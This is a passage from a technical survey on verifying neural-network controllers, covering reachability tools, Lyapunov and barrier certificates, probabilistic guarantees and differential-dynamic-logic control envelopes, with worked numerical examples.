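| Cart on a spring, staying within limits | 9.0 s | 2.9 s, 12 pieces | 66 s, 240 pieces |
| Double pendulum, less robust network | Unknown | 67 s, 225 pieces | 825 s, 72 pieces |
| Quadrotor | 33 s | 3,466 s, 1,024 pieces | Unknown; 10 s for a smaller start |
| Spacecraft docking | Unknown | No result | Unknown; 7 s for a smaller start |
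| Cart and pole | 227 s for a smaller start | Unknown | No result |

Cruise control is easy for all of the tools because the starting speeds vary by only 0.2 metres per second, the equations are nearly linear, and the run has just 50 control steps. immrax took 0.12 seconds on the continuous-feedback version.

The double pendulum has two rods joined end to end, with a motor at each joint. Its equations divide by an expression that contains a squared cosine, and all four state variables start anywhere between 1 and 1.3. CORA returned "unknown" after 5.6 seconds, and Sasaki and colleagues don't explain why. The two tools that succeeded split the starting set into many pieces, so CORA's analysis may have needed splitting rather than a better kind of set. The network labelled "more robust" violates its requirement, but that requirement has tighter limits. A run that starts at 1.3 in every dimension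 breaks them within 18 control periods.

For the quadrotor, CROWN-Reach spent an average of 3.4 seconds on each of its 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach kept only first-degree terms in the starting state, and this linear approximation may be poor over starting ranges 0.8 wide. Covering the original set with pieces as small as the one JuliaReach could prove would take a trillion ten-second runs, or about 300,000 years.

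Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty of the docking case to its nonlinear speed limit. This cannot be the whole explanation, because CORA's reachable set itself grew out of control, and a simpler requirement would not prevent that. The fastest start at the nearest point is also only just below the limit, so even a slight over-approximation of its speed prevents a proof.

The cart and pole runs for 500 control steps and has a very small target. Its angle starts within 0.1 of upright and must be within 0.001 after eight seconds, or 400 steps. If the loop shrinks the range by the same percentage at each step, it must shrink it by at least 1.1%. At that rate, an analysis that adds an error e per step can never get the range below about 87e, just as a constant disturbance keeps the two-neuron loop away from zero. To reach the target, the error per step must stay below about 0.00001.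 CORA managed this only for the reduced starting range.

Rounding and integration errors in an ordinary simulation can also make a "falsified" verdict wrong, so CORA and JuliaReach recompute a failing run with sets to prove that the model violates the specification. For the model airplane, JuliaReach starts from the highest value in each dimension and finds a violation within seven control periods.

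The published results are contradictory for the rigid-body case, where the requirement is that a rotating body avoids an unsafe set. The results table lists immrax's verdict as falsified, but the text lists it as verified. According to the case description, the requirement does not hold, although the other three tools proved that it does. Anyone who relies on such a verdict should rerun the published code.

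Five tools took part in 2025, when Manzanas Lopez and colleagues also included NNV. The other four returned in 2026, and their verdicts barely changed. They mainly got faster. JuliaReach's time for the double pendulum, for example, fell from 40 minutes to 14.

### Working backwards

A tool can also start from the unsafe set or the goal and compute which states lead there. With disturbances, this can mean the states that must lead there or the states that may. Suppose a push w of at most 0.1 in either direction acts on the two-neuron loop, so that the next state is 0.2x + w. The next state must land between −0.2 and 0.2 if x is between −0.5 and 0.5, and it lands there for at least some pushes if x is between −1.5 and 1.5.

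If the range is a goal, a sound tool computes the set of states that are certain to reach it. The tool may leave out some of these states but must not include any others. If the range is unsafe, the tool computes the set of states that might reach it, and it may include extra states but must not leave any out.

Backward steps are harder than forward ones because the tool has to consider every state in the operating region as a possible predecessor, and bounds on a network are loose over a wide region. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* narrows the search by computing a box of possible predecessors from the whole region, then repeating the calculation with that box as the new region until the box stops shrinking. For the rigid body, this reduced the volume of the box after five backward steps by a factor of about 200. To find states that must reach a goal, the tool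 tests sample points, fits a box to the ones that reach it, and confirms the box with a forward calculation.

The full FABRIC method computes sets of states forward from the starting set and backward from the goal or the unsafe set. The loop reaches its goal if the last forward set lies inside the backward set. It is safe if no forward set touches the unsafe set and the last forward set contains no state that may lead to the unsafe set in the remaining steps. The table gives the combined time for the reach and avoid checks, using the largest network tested for each plant.

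| Plant | Steps forward + backward | Forward analysis alone | FABRIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart on a spring | 15 + 5 | 3.3 s | 26 s |
| Unicycle | 47 + 3 | 2,928 s | 793 s |
| Rigid body | 8 + 2 | 7,223 s | 14,841 s |

The combination saved time only on the unicycle. The user also has to choose how many steps to take in each direction, because the method does not yet do this automatically. Running a forward analysis first is therefore the safer default.

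### Controllers with memory

A recurrent network keeps numbers from one run to the next, so the same measurement can lead to different commands. These stored numbers are part of the loop's state, so a verification tool has to track them along with the plant's position and speed.

*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) computes reachable sets with hybrid zonotopes. These are zonotopes with linear equations between their unknowns, some of which can only be −1 or 1. Those two values can represent the two sides of a ReLU, so the set is exact and may consist of many separate pieces. The method computes a set of pairs, each with a starting state and the state it leads to after a given number of steps. Restricting the starting states to the initial set gives the forward reachable set, and restricting the resulting states to the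 unsafe set gives the backward reachable set.

Every unstable neuron adds one switch at every time step, so exact sets soon require a lot of computation. Zhang and Xu let the user limit the number of switches. For a neuron whose input ranges from ℓ to h, the area between the ReLU curve and its linear relaxation is −ℓh/2. The method keeps the neurons with the largest areas exact and relaxes the rest.

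Their main example has two carts connected by springs and dampers, with four state variables. A network with eight memory units controls them. The analysis covers states up to step 5, by which point nine neurons are unstable. The plant is itself a recurrent network with four memory units, trained to imitate the equations of the carts, so the computed sets are exact only for that imitation.

### Errors in the measured state

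Hamilton-Jacobi methods put a grid over the state space instead of following a set. Each state gets a safety margin, such as its distance to the nearest obstacle, which is zero or negative in a collision. Working backwards from the final time, the tool then computes

value now = min(margin now, worst value one moment later)

where "worst" covers all permitted disturbances. The result is the smallest margin that the loop can encounter from that state, so the loop is safe from every state with a positive value. For very short time steps, this rule becomes a differential equation named after Hamilton and Jacobi.

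Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, account for errors in the state estimate, which the competition cases leave out. At each grid point, they consider every estimate within the error bound, compute a set containing every command the controller might return, and apply the worst command in that set.

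One of the plants Lin and colleagues study is an aircraft that taxis at 5 metres per second and must stay within 10 metres of the centre line. A neural network estimates its position and heading from camera images, and a short formula turns the estimates into a steering command. The researchers measure the network's errors on simulated images, without analysing the network itself, and prove that the loop is safe for 20 seconds if the errors stay within a bound that covers 99.68% of those measured.

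The remaining 0.32% matters because the network processes many images in a run. If it processes ten images a second and its errors are independent, almost half of all 20-second runs would contain at least one error outside the bound. The proof does not apply to those runs, although the aircraft may still stay on the runway.

Their other plant is a rover that drives between obstacles in the dark, controlled by a network trained to imitate a model predictive controller. The rover's position error grows by 0.1 metres per second until it switches on its headlights. Bounding the network on a grid of 100 million points took about half an hour on a GPU, and computing the values took another 20 seconds. Lin and colleagues used the result to derive a rule that switches the lights on only when safety requires it. Running 10,000 random simulations of the original controller from each grid state missed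 many of the unsafe states.

They also compared their method with NNV on a simplified rover with one obstacle. NNV's set of unsafe starting states was 1.9 times as large as theirs for a horizon of 0.5 seconds and 3.2 times as large for 2.5 seconds. NNV enclosed its set in a box at every step, so the comparison mainly shows how much error wrapping adds and is weaker evidence about Taylor models or polynomial zonotopes.

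The grid limits the method to plants with few state variables. At 100 points per dimension, a grid over the quadrotor's 12 state variables would need 10^24 points. A grid calculation also has numerical error, which a strict proof has to bound.

### After the last step

All the requirements in the competition end at a fixed time, so a proof that a controller meets them does not cover the next control period. The cruise controller that always returns zero is safe for five seconds but breaks the safety rule before the seventh. The proof for the unicycle shows that the car is in its target box at ten seconds, but not that it stays there.

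A forward analysis can sometimes cover all future time without further computation. If the set at step 4 lies inside the starting set, every state at step 4 is also a possible starting state. The sets for steps 1 to 4 therefore cover the next four steps as well, and the argument repeats forever. In the delayed two-neuron loop, for example, the current x is within 0.43 of zero by step 4 and the previous x is within 0.998, so the pair is back inside the starting box. The largest value on the way is 1.7, which proves that x never exceeds 1.7 at any later step. The analysis that boxes the pair at every step can't prove this because its boxes never return to the starting set.

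The return can be to any earlier set. A tool only has to compare each new set with the earlier ones at the instants when the controller runs. All state variables have to return, including the memory of a recurrent network, and the equations and disturbance bounds must not change with time. The argument fails for VerticalCAS, because its countdown never goes back up, and for cruise control while the car in front keeps slowing down. A return also doesn't prove that the loop settles, because a state that oscillates forever can stay inside the same sets.

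## Proving stability and safety for all time

Forward analysis covers all future time only if one of the sets it computes lies inside an earlier one. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug delivery system, describes step-by-step tools as limited to finite horizons because their errors compound. A certificate is a function of the state that must satisfy an inequality over a single control step, which avoids this problem. If the inequality holds throughout a region that the state cannot leave, it holds at every later step. The tool then has to bound one step over a wide region instead of hundreds of steps from a narrow one.

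### Lyapunov functions

A Lyapunov function V gives every state a number, much like an energy. In discrete time it has to meet two conditions:

- V is zero at the target and positive everywhere else.
- V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ) V(state), where κ is a fixed number above 0 and at most 1.

Suppose the second condition holds at every state in the level set where V < ρ. From any such state, the next state has V ≤ (1 − κ)V < ρ, so it is also in the set. The level set is therefore invariant, and the condition applies again at every step. After k steps, V is at most (1 − κ)^k times its starting value, so V tends to zero. If V is continuous and the level set is bounded, the state must approach the target, because V is zero only there.

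In the two-neuron loop, the next state is 0.2x. With V = x², V(next state) = 0.04x² = 0.04V, so κ = 0.96. This holds for every x, so the loop settles from any starting state.

Other loops need a less obvious V. The delayed loop with the weaker controller, x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) − 0.5x(k−1), also settles. Write y for the previous state. The natural guess V = x² + y² fails, because the pair (1, −1) leads to (1.7, 1) and V rises from 2 to 3.89. But

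V = x² − 1.2xy + 0.5y²

is positive away from zero and halves at every step. A failed candidate therefore does not show that a loop is unstable.

### The region of attraction

Real motors have limits, so suppose the two-neuron loop can only apply commands between −0.1 and 0.1. When x is above 0.1, the network's output of −x is out of range, so the loop applies −0.1 and the next state is 1.2x − 0.1. At x = 0.5, the state stays at 0.5. Between 0.1 and 0.5 it shrinks, and above 0.5 it grows because the motor's largest command is too small to stop it.

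Starting from a state of 0.49, the loop takes 21 steps to get below 0.1 and then settles quickly. Starting from 0.51, it passes 1 after 22 steps and keeps growing. The region of attraction, the set of starting states from which the loop settles, is everything strictly between −0.5 and 0.5.

V = x² still works because it decreases at every state in this region except zero, but the decrease becomes very small near the edge. Requiring V to decrease by at least 1% a step certifies only the states within 0.488 of zero, and requiring 10% reduces this to 0.398. A certificate proves that a set lies inside the region of attraction, but the region may be larger than that set.

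### A check over a box

Verification tools such as α,β-CROWN check statements over boxes, but the edges of a level set depend on V and are usually curved. Early methods required V to fall everywhere in a box, then used the largest level set that fit inside it. For the loop with limited commands, that requirement fails on the box from −1 to 1 because V rises at 0.8.

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, replaced this requirement with a weaker one. At every state x in the box, at least one of these has to hold:

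- V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x), and the next state is in the box.
- V(x) ≥ ρ.

With κ = 0.01 and ρ = 0.23, the limited loop passes. From the state 0.3, the next state is 0.26, so V falls. From 0.8, V rises, but V does not need to fall there because 0.8² = 0.64 is above ρ, which puts the state outside the certified set.

The next state has to stay in the box because the level set may extend beyond it, where the tool has checked nothing. The certified set is the part of the level set inside the box, and it can touch the box's edges. Yang and colleagues give the example of a closed-loop system with two state variables that both shrink by 10% at each step. With V equal to the sum of squares and a box from −1 to 1 in each dimension, the new check certifies the whole box, with an area of 4, while the old method certifies only the circle inside it, with an area of 3.14. In six dimensions, the corresponding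 box has 12 times the volume of the ball inside it.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* that training can also satisfy the check trivially, by making V so large almost everywhere that the region where V < ρ contains hardly any states. A "verified" stability result therefore means little without the size of that region.

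### The box around the target

Branch and bound has difficulty at the target. In the original two-neuron loop, on a box from 0 to r, V(next state) lies between 0 and 0.04r², and V(x) lies between 0 and r². A tool that bounds the two separately can't rule out V(next state) = 0.04r² together with V(x) = 0, so it can't prove that V falls.

Cutting the box in half settles the outer piece, where V(x) is at least 0.25r². The inner piece, from 0 to r/2, has the same problem as the original box, so however many times the tool splits, one unresolved box touching the target remains.

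Bounding the difference jointly gives −0.96x², which is never positive, but when V is a neural network the terms rarely cancel so neatly. The usual remedy is to exclude a small level set around the target. If the tool excludes states within 0.01 of zero, seven halvings of the interval from 0 to 1 are enough. It then has to check how far from zero the loop can move in one step from inside the excluded set. Even interval arithmetic bounds that distance by 0.022, so every run ends up within 0.022 of zero and stays there. Proving convergence to zero takes a separate argument near the target.

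A numerical tolerance has a similar effect. In one example from the α,β-CROWN tutorial, Li and colleagues use κ = 0.1 and allow the inequality to be violated by up to 0.000001. This guarantees only that V falls to about 0.00001. If V = x², that puts x within 0.0032 of the target.

### Continuous time

If the controller acts continuously, the proof uses the rate at which V changes instead of the difference in V between two steps. By the chain rule, this rate is the gradient of V multiplied by the velocity of the state. For the plant dx/dt = 0.2x + u with the two-neuron network, V = x² changes at the rate 2x × (−0.8x) = −1.6x².

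Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, use two levels, c₁ < c₂, and check two conditions:

- V falls at every state in the box where V is between c₁ and c₂.
- At every state on the edge of the box where V ≤ c₂, the velocity points into the box.

Every run that starts with V ≤ c₂ then reaches V ≤ c₁ in finite time and stays there. Because the path is continuous, leaving the inner set would require V to increase across the band where it decreases.

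The edge condition restricts the shape of the level set. On the edge of a pendulum's box where the angle is largest, a positive angular velocity carries the state out of the box, so the level set can touch this edge only where the pendulum is swinging back. The proof also assumes continuous feedback, so it does not cover sample-and-hold control.

### Barrier functions

A loop can be safe without settling. The delayed two-neuron loop with its original weights, x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) − x(k−1), oscillates forever, so no Lyapunov function exists for it. A barrier function h can still prove that it stays within limits. It has to meet three conditions:

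- h ≥ 0 at every starting state.
- h < 0 at every unsafe state.
- h(next state) ≥ λh(state) wherever h(state) ≥ 0, for some fixed λ between 0 and 1.

The third condition keeps h from becoming negative, so the loop never reaches an unsafe state. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) uses the opposite sign convention, with positive values for unsafe states.

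For the oscillating loop, again with y as the previous state, take

h = 1 − x² + 1.2xy − y²

Substituting the next pair, (1.2x − y, x), gives exactly the same expression, so h never changes. If x starts between −1 and 1 and the first command is zero, then y = 0 and h = 1 − x², which is not negative. To see which states h rules out, rewrite it as

h = 1 − 0.64x² − (y − 0.6x)²

This is negative whenever |x| exceeds 1.25, so the loop never goes beyond that limit. The run described earlier, which started at 1, comes within 0.004 of it. Forward analysis could not have proved this bound, because none of the exact reachable sets from these starting states falls inside an earlier one.

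In continuous time, the third condition becomes

rate of change of h ≥ −αh

for some positive α. The loop may approach the limit, but the closer it gets, the more slowly h may fall. Checking this requires the gradient of h, which does not exist everywhere if h is a ReLU network. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) deals with this difficulty, because the usual derivative conditions do not apply at the kinks.

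With disturbances, the inequality becomes V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ)V + v, where v bounds the effect of any disturbance. The set V ≤ ρ is invariant if v ≤ κρ, because then (1 − κ)ρ + v ≤ ρ. For the two-neuron loop with pushes of at most d, V = |x| gives κ = 0.8 and v = d. Setting ρ = 1 then gives d ≤ 0.8, which matches the earlier limit for staying between −1 and 1. A tool checks the inequality over a box that includes the disturbance as an extra dimension.

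*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) considers disturbances whose maximum size depends on the state. Under such disturbances, the state can still converge to zero. For example, if the disturbance is never larger than 0.5|x|, the two-neuron loop shrinks the state by at least 30% a step.

### Sums of squares and quadratic constraints

None of these theorems gives a method for finding V or h. One classical method is to look for a polynomial V and prove that V(x) − V(next state) is positive by writing it as a sum of squares. A semidefinite programming solver can search for both V and the sum of squares. This works for polynomial plants and controllers, but a ReLU network is not a polynomial. Quadratic constraints address this by replacing the network with inequalities that its output always satisfies.

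The two-neuron loop with limited commands shows how the two fit together. For x between −0.4 and 0.4, the command always lies between −x and −0.25x, so

(u + x)(u + 0.25x) ≤ 0

Expanding both sides confirms that

x² − (1.2x + u)² + 2(u + x)(u + 0.25x) = (u + 0.05x)² + 0.0575x²

The right side is positive unless x and u are both zero. The last term on the left is never positive, so x² − (1.2x + u)² must be positive, and V = x² therefore falls. Similar identities exist for every range narrower than ±0.5, so here the method recovers the whole region of attraction. With many neurons, the inequalities discard more information and the semidefinite program grows quickly.

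*Learning-Enabled Polynomial Lyapunov Function Synthesis via High-Accuracy Counterexample-Guided Framework* uses machine learning to propose a polynomial Lyapunov function, then checks it with a sum-of-squares solver, as older methods do.

### Neural certificates and counterexamples

V can also be a neural network that engineers train together with the controller. Training alternates between two steps. One searches for states that violate the conditions, and the other adjusts both networks to remove the violations. Part of the requirement can be built in. Yang and colleagues, for example, use

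V(x) = |N(x) − N(target)| + a weighted distance from the target

where N is a network. This is zero at the target and positive elsewhere whatever the weights of N are, so the tool only has to check that V falls and the next state stays in the box.

Early versions searched for violations with an SMT or mixed-integer solver, which also provided the final proof. Mixed-integer solvers need a piecewise-linear plant, or an approximation of one. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) notes that SMT solvers such as dReal scale poorly to deep networks. Yang and colleagues instead search with gradients, which is fast but can miss violations. They run α,β-CROWN only after training.

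Li and colleagues extended α,β-CROWN to bound the gradients that continuous-time proofs need, and compared it with dReal on the same systems.

| System | State variables | dReal | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car following a path, large steering limit | 2 | 114 s | 3.8 s |
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 1,480 s | 3.6 s |
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 39,265 s | 3.9 s |
| Cart and pole | 4 | No result | 76,443 s |

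The last row took 21 hours because products of gradients and velocities are hard to enclose between linear functions, and the two extra dimensions multiply the number of boxes.

Part of the speed comes from how the tool chooses the levels c₁ and c₂. Earlier methods guessed a level, ran the whole proof and then tried another. Li and colleagues' tool moves the levels during a single run, whenever it finds a counterexample, to exclude that counterexample from the band between them. Boxes it has already verified stay verified because the band only shrinks.

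Training can also optimize provable bounds directly. In *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026), a barrier function is valid once training converges and needs no separate check.

### The regions proved since 2024

Yang and colleagues made these proofs work for a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane and has six state variables. Its controller has two layers of eight neurons. Under the old requirement that V fall throughout the box, the gradient search kept finding violations however long they trained. With the new check, α,β-CROWN proved stability in 1.1 hours. Shi and colleagues then cut the time to 49 seconds and made the region 16 times as large by training on the verifier's bounds.

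Both methods need a box chosen in advance, which limits the region. Li and colleagues avoid this with a theorem by Vladimir Zubov. It describes a function W that is zero at the target, lies below 1 throughout the region of attraction and approaches 1 at its edge. One such function is

W(x) = tanh(a × accumulated distance from the target)

where a is a positive constant and the distance, raised to some power, accumulates over the whole run from x. The total is finite if the run settles fast enough and infinite if it never does.

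The first stage trains V to fit this description. It uses some states where V is clearly below 1 and others where V is close to 1, so that they cover both sides of the estimated edge. It also simulates runs that start inside the region and enlarges the box to contain every run that settles. The second stage searches for violations and removes them.

The table compares the average region size with the best average from earlier methods. Size is the area for systems with two state variables and the corresponding volume for systems with more.

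| System | State variables | Earlier methods | Two-stage method | Evidence for the two-stage result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 20 | 58 | Proof |
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 488 | 2,947 | Proof |
| Car following a path, large steering limit | 2 | 24 | 122 | Proof |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 0.93 | 306 | Proof |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 45 | 6.6 million | No violation found by gradient search |
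| Full quadrotor | 12 | None | 1.2 billion | Sampled runs all settled |

The two-stage method succeeded in all five training runs on every system, by the standard in the last column. Earlier methods were less consistent. On a pendulum with a weak motor, the method of Yang and colleagues succeeded in 60% of runs, and that of Shi and colleagues in 40%.

The largest gain, about 150,000 times for the planar quadrotor, is unproved. For that system, α,β-CROWN proved only that the loop never leaves a smaller level set, not that it settles. That proof took 58 hours. For the full quadrotor, more than a million sampled runs settled, but longer searches often still found states where V does not decrease.

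Comparing volumes also exaggerates progress in high dimensions. A factor of 150,000 in six dimensions corresponds to a region about 7 times as wide in each direction, and the cart and pole's factor of 330 corresponds to one about 4 times as wide. The pendulum's area counts some physical positions more than once. In one run, its box allowed speeds up to 120 radians per second, and one full turn of angles across that speed range has an area of only 1,508. The comparison is also inexact because the earlier methods work in discrete time.

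The excluded inner sets are small compared with these regions, but not always small in absolute terms. For the cart and pole, the inner set takes up 0.003% of the region but has the same volume as a four-dimensional box 0.35 wide in each dimension. Reaching the inner set would not satisfy the ARCH-COMP requirement for a similar cart and pole, which allows an error of only 0.001.

A good controller can succeed in simulation and still fail verification. After the first training stage alone, all sampled runs of the cart and pole settled, but none of the five trained pairs of controller and V passed verification. The loop may well have been stable, but V was not yet a valid certificate.

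Contraction is another way to handle higher dimensions. It requires any two nearby runs to approach each other. In the original two-neuron loop they do, and differences shrink by 80% a step. With limited commands, the states 0.3 and 0.4 move to 0.26 and 0.38, so the distance between them grows from 0.1 to 0.12 even though both runs settle. A trained network can correct for this by supplying a distance measure that varies with the state. *Learning certified neural network controllers using contraction and interval analysis* reports a verified region for a quadrotor with ten state variables after less than ten minutes of training. Its check evaluates 2^n corner cases for n state variables, which is 1,024 here but doubles with every added variable.

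### Errors in published proofs

A Lyapunov proof makes sense only if the loop can rest at its target. Li and colleagues found that two earlier continuous-time methods did not ensure this. In one, the network always returned zero at the target, although a car following a curved path needs a nonzero steering command there. In the other, a controller returned 0.37 where the plant needed zero. Such an error pushes the system away from its target. Designers can prevent this by subtracting the network's output at the target from its output in every state, then adding the command the plant needs at the target.

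Yang and colleagues found a different mistake in a 2023 proof for a planar aircraft that takes off vertically. The proof was supposed to exclude only states where all six variables were below 0.1 in size. The code instead excluded every state where at least one variable was below 0.1. If each variable ranges from −1 to 1, this excludes 47% of the volume instead of a millionth. After the original authors corrected the code, training no longer succeeded on this system. A reader who wants to trust a certificate should therefore check which states the code covers.

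### When the controller sees only measurements

The proofs so far assume the network receives the full state. Often it receives only some measurements, such as an angle but not its velocity. An observer then estimates the state. It predicts the next state from the plant's equations and corrects the prediction by comparing the expected measurement with the actual one. The proof has to include the estimation error e as part of the state, which can double the number of dimensions.

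Suppose the two-neuron controller acts on an estimate x + e, and the observer halves its error at every step. The loop becomes

next x = 0.2x − e, next e = 0.5e

The function V = x² + 2e², which gives the estimation error e more weight than the plant state x, falls from every state except the target. With equal weights, V = x² + e² rises from 1 to 1.25 when it starts at x = 0 and e = 1, because the controller corrects an error that exists only in the estimate and pushes the plant to −1.

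Yang and colleagues trained the controller, the observer and V together and gave the first such proofs for neural networks. Their pendulum controller measures only the angle and can apply at most a third of the torque that gravity exerts on a horizontal pendulum. α,β-CROWN verified it in 94 seconds. Their quadrotor measures distances along six lidar rays and must hold its height. The proof covered four plant variables and four estimation errors and took 8.9 hours.

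Shi and colleagues reduced this to 0.8 hours, with a region 164 times as large. But the new region fills only about 0.1% of a box that extends 0.1 metres above and below the target height. The region has eight dimensions, so a 164-fold increase in volume makes it less than twice as wide in each direction. Both quadrotor proofs also assume exact lidar readings, so the only uncertainty is in the initial state and its estimate.

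### Random disturbances

A worst-case proof needs a limit on every disturbance. Wind gusts and sensor noise often have no clear limit, but very large values are rare. If engineers know the probability distribution, they can require V to fall on average instead of for every possible disturbance. Mathematicians call a quantity that never rises on average a supermartingale.

Zikelic (2025), in *Neural Control with Certificates for Safe Autonomy*, gives conditions under which a loop reaches a target set before any unsafe state with probability at least p:

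- V is never negative.
- V ≤ 1 at every starting state.
- V ≥ 1/(1 − p) at every unsafe state.
- The expected value of V falls by at least a fixed ε > 0 at each step, from every state outside the target set where V ≤ 1/(1 − p).

A gambler who starts with £1, cannot go into debt and never gains on average has at most a 1% chance of ever holding £100. Likewise, V has at most a 1% chance of rising from 1 to the threshold of 100, which gives p = 99%. Because V keeps falling on average and cannot go below zero, a run that avoids the unsafe states eventually reaches the target set.

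An example is the two-neuron loop with a random push at each step, normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1. The state starts between −1 and 1, the target set is the states within 0.2 of zero, and states at least 2 from zero are unsafe. For V = x², the expected next value is 0.04x² + 0.01, which is lower than x² everywhere outside the target set. V is at most 1 at the start and at least 4 at the unsafe states, so p is 1 − 1/4 = 75%.

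The true probability is far higher, since only a push of about 18 standard deviations could take the loop from 1 to 2. A steeper function raises the proved probability, to 94% with V = x⁴ and 99.6% with V = x⁸. A low proved probability may therefore be due to the choice of V rather than a poor controller.

To check such conditions for a neural V, Zikelic's method divides the state space into cells and tests the expected fall at the centre of each. The fall there must exceed a margin that covers how much it can vary within the cell. For V = x², the expected fall is 0.96x² − 0.01, which changes by at most 3.84 per unit of x between −2 and 2. Cells that extend 0.005 either side of their centre therefore need a margin of about 0.019. A cell centred at x = 0.2 passes, because the fall there is 0.028, but a cell twice as wide would fail. The expected value rarely has a formula, so the method also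 divides the range of disturbances into cells and adds up an upper bound for each.

The guarantee ends when the loop reaches the target set. Normally distributed disturbances have no maximum size, so at each later step there is a tiny chance that the state moves past 2. If the loop ran forever, this would eventually happen with probability one. A useful safety claim for such disturbances has to state a time limit as well as a probability.

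## Proving a safe rule first and checking the network against it

A Lyapunov or barrier proof usually applies to only one network, so an engineer who retrains the network has to repeat the proof. A control envelope avoids part of that work. It is a rule listing the commands allowed in each state. The engineer proves once, without referring to any network, that every controller obeying the rule keeps the plant safe forever. An open-loop verifier then only has to show that each retrained network obeys the rule.

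In the two-neuron loop, suppose x has to stay between −1 and 1. The next state is 1.2x + u, so the envelope is

−1 − 1.2x ≤ u ≤ 1 − 1.2x

At x = 1, for example, the rule allows any command between −2.2 and −0.2. A controller that satisfies the rule keeps x in range at the next step, where the rule applies again, so x stays in range forever. The network's u = −x satisfies it for every x between −1 and 1, and so would u = −0.5x. The version with tripled weights violates it, because it returns −3 at x = 1. The rule guarantees only safety. A controller with u = −2.2x also satisfies it, but a state that starts at 1 then alternates between 1 and −1 forever.

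### A rule for braking

A car drives at speed v towards a stationary obstacle. Its controller runs at least once every T seconds and either brakes at B or accelerates at A. The car can still stop in time if

gap ≥ v²/(2B)

Full braking preserves this condition. The gap and the stopping distance v²/(2B) both shrink at the rate v, so the difference between them stays constant until the car stops.

Accelerating is safe only if the car could still stop after T more seconds:

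- While accelerating, it covers vT + AT²/2.
- Its speed rises to v + AT.
- From that speed, it needs (v + AT)²/(2B) to stop, which equals v²/(2B) + (A/B)(vT + AT²/2).

Adding the two distances gives the rule. The car may accelerate only if

gap ≥ v²/(2B) + (1 + A/B)(AT²/2 + Tv)

The table uses B = 5 m/s², A = 2 m/s² and T = 0.1 s.

| Speed | Stopping distance | Smallest gap for accelerating |
|---|---|---|
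| 10 m/s | 10 m | 11.4 m |
| 20 m/s | 40 m | 42.8 m |
| 30 m/s | 90 m | 94.2 m |

The network therefore has to command braking whenever the gap is at least the stopping distance but below the value in the last column. At 20 m/s, that range is 40 to 42.8 metres. The rule allows any command at larger gaps, and it doesn't cover smaller ones because a car that starts with enough room and follows the rule never reaches them. The verifier searches for a speed and a gap in this range at which the network accelerates. If it proves that none exist, the car never hits the obstacle, however long it drives.

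The rule leaves no safety margin. If the network accelerates for 0.1 seconds at 20 m/s with a gap of 42.5 metres, the car is left about 0.3 metres short of the room it needs to stop, and even with full braking it collides at 1.8 m/s. The control period may vary up to T seconds, because accelerating for less time uses less room. A controller that ran only once a second would need a gap of 69.4 metres at the same speed.

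### Reading a proof in differential dynamic logic

Differential dynamic logic is a formal language for statements about programs that control continuous motion. In the notation that Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, use, the braking claim looks like this, where "enough" stands for the condition for accelerating:

```
gap ≥ v²/(2B)  →
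[ ( (a := −B  ∪  (?enough; a := A));
    t := 0;
    {gap' = −v, v' = a, t' = 1  &  v ≥ 0 and t ≤ T}
  )* ]  gap ≥ 0
```

The arrow means "if the left side holds, so does the right". Square brackets around a program mean that the statement following them holds after every possible run. Inside the brackets, := assigns a value, ∪ means that either option may be taken, and a question mark discards the run if the condition after it is false. The braces contain the plant's differential equations, which the plant may follow for any length of time while the conditions after & hold. The star means that everything may repeat any number of times, so the claim has no time limit.

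KeYmaera X is an interactive theorem prover for this logic. The user supplies a loop invariant, here gap ≥ v²/(2B), and a script of proof rules. The prover must then show that the invariant holds at the start, that every pass through the loop preserves it, and that it implies gap ≥ 0. The rules reduce these claims to inequalities between real numbers, which a decision procedure can settle. The rules can compare rates of change, as in the braking argument above, so the prover does not need a formula for the car's path. A, B and T remain symbols, so one proof covers all their positive values.

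Discarding runs can hide failures, as in the faulty car model Selvaraj and colleagues described. Here it is harmless because the controller is always allowed to brake.

### From the rule to a question about the network

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, automate the second half of the work. Their method, VerSAILLE, starts from an envelope that someone has already proved safe, together with its invariant. An existing technique called ModelPlex converts the envelope into a formula that relates the state before a control decision to the command after it. If the formula is true, the envelope allows that command. VerSAILLE then asks an open-loop verifier for a state where

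the invariant holds and the network's command makes the formula false

If no such state exists, the safety proof also applies to the network. Teuber and colleagues justify this step by describing the network as a program in the same logic and proving that the envelope allows everything the program does. After retraining the network, engineers only have to repeat the search. They can also use the formula to check commands while the machine is running.

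A network gives sensible commands only in the range of states it was trained on, so the method lets the user limit every variable and discards runs that leave the limits. In the cruise-control case, the limit on the distance to the car in front is 100. "Safe for ever" therefore means safe while the distance stays below 100, and the theorem does not cover a car that drops further back and then returns too fast.

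### Conditions with squares and many cases

The stopping distance contains v², while the off-the-shelf verifiers that Teuber and colleagues built on accept only linear conditions. Real envelopes also combine many conditions with "and" and "or". Their algorithm, Mosaic, handles both problems in four steps:

1. It encloses each curved condition between straight lines. For speeds between 20 and 22 m/s, for example, v²/10 lies between 4.2v − 44.1 and 4.2v − 44, a strip only 0.1 metres wide.
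2. It cuts the states into regions that do not overlap and lists the forbidden commands for each.
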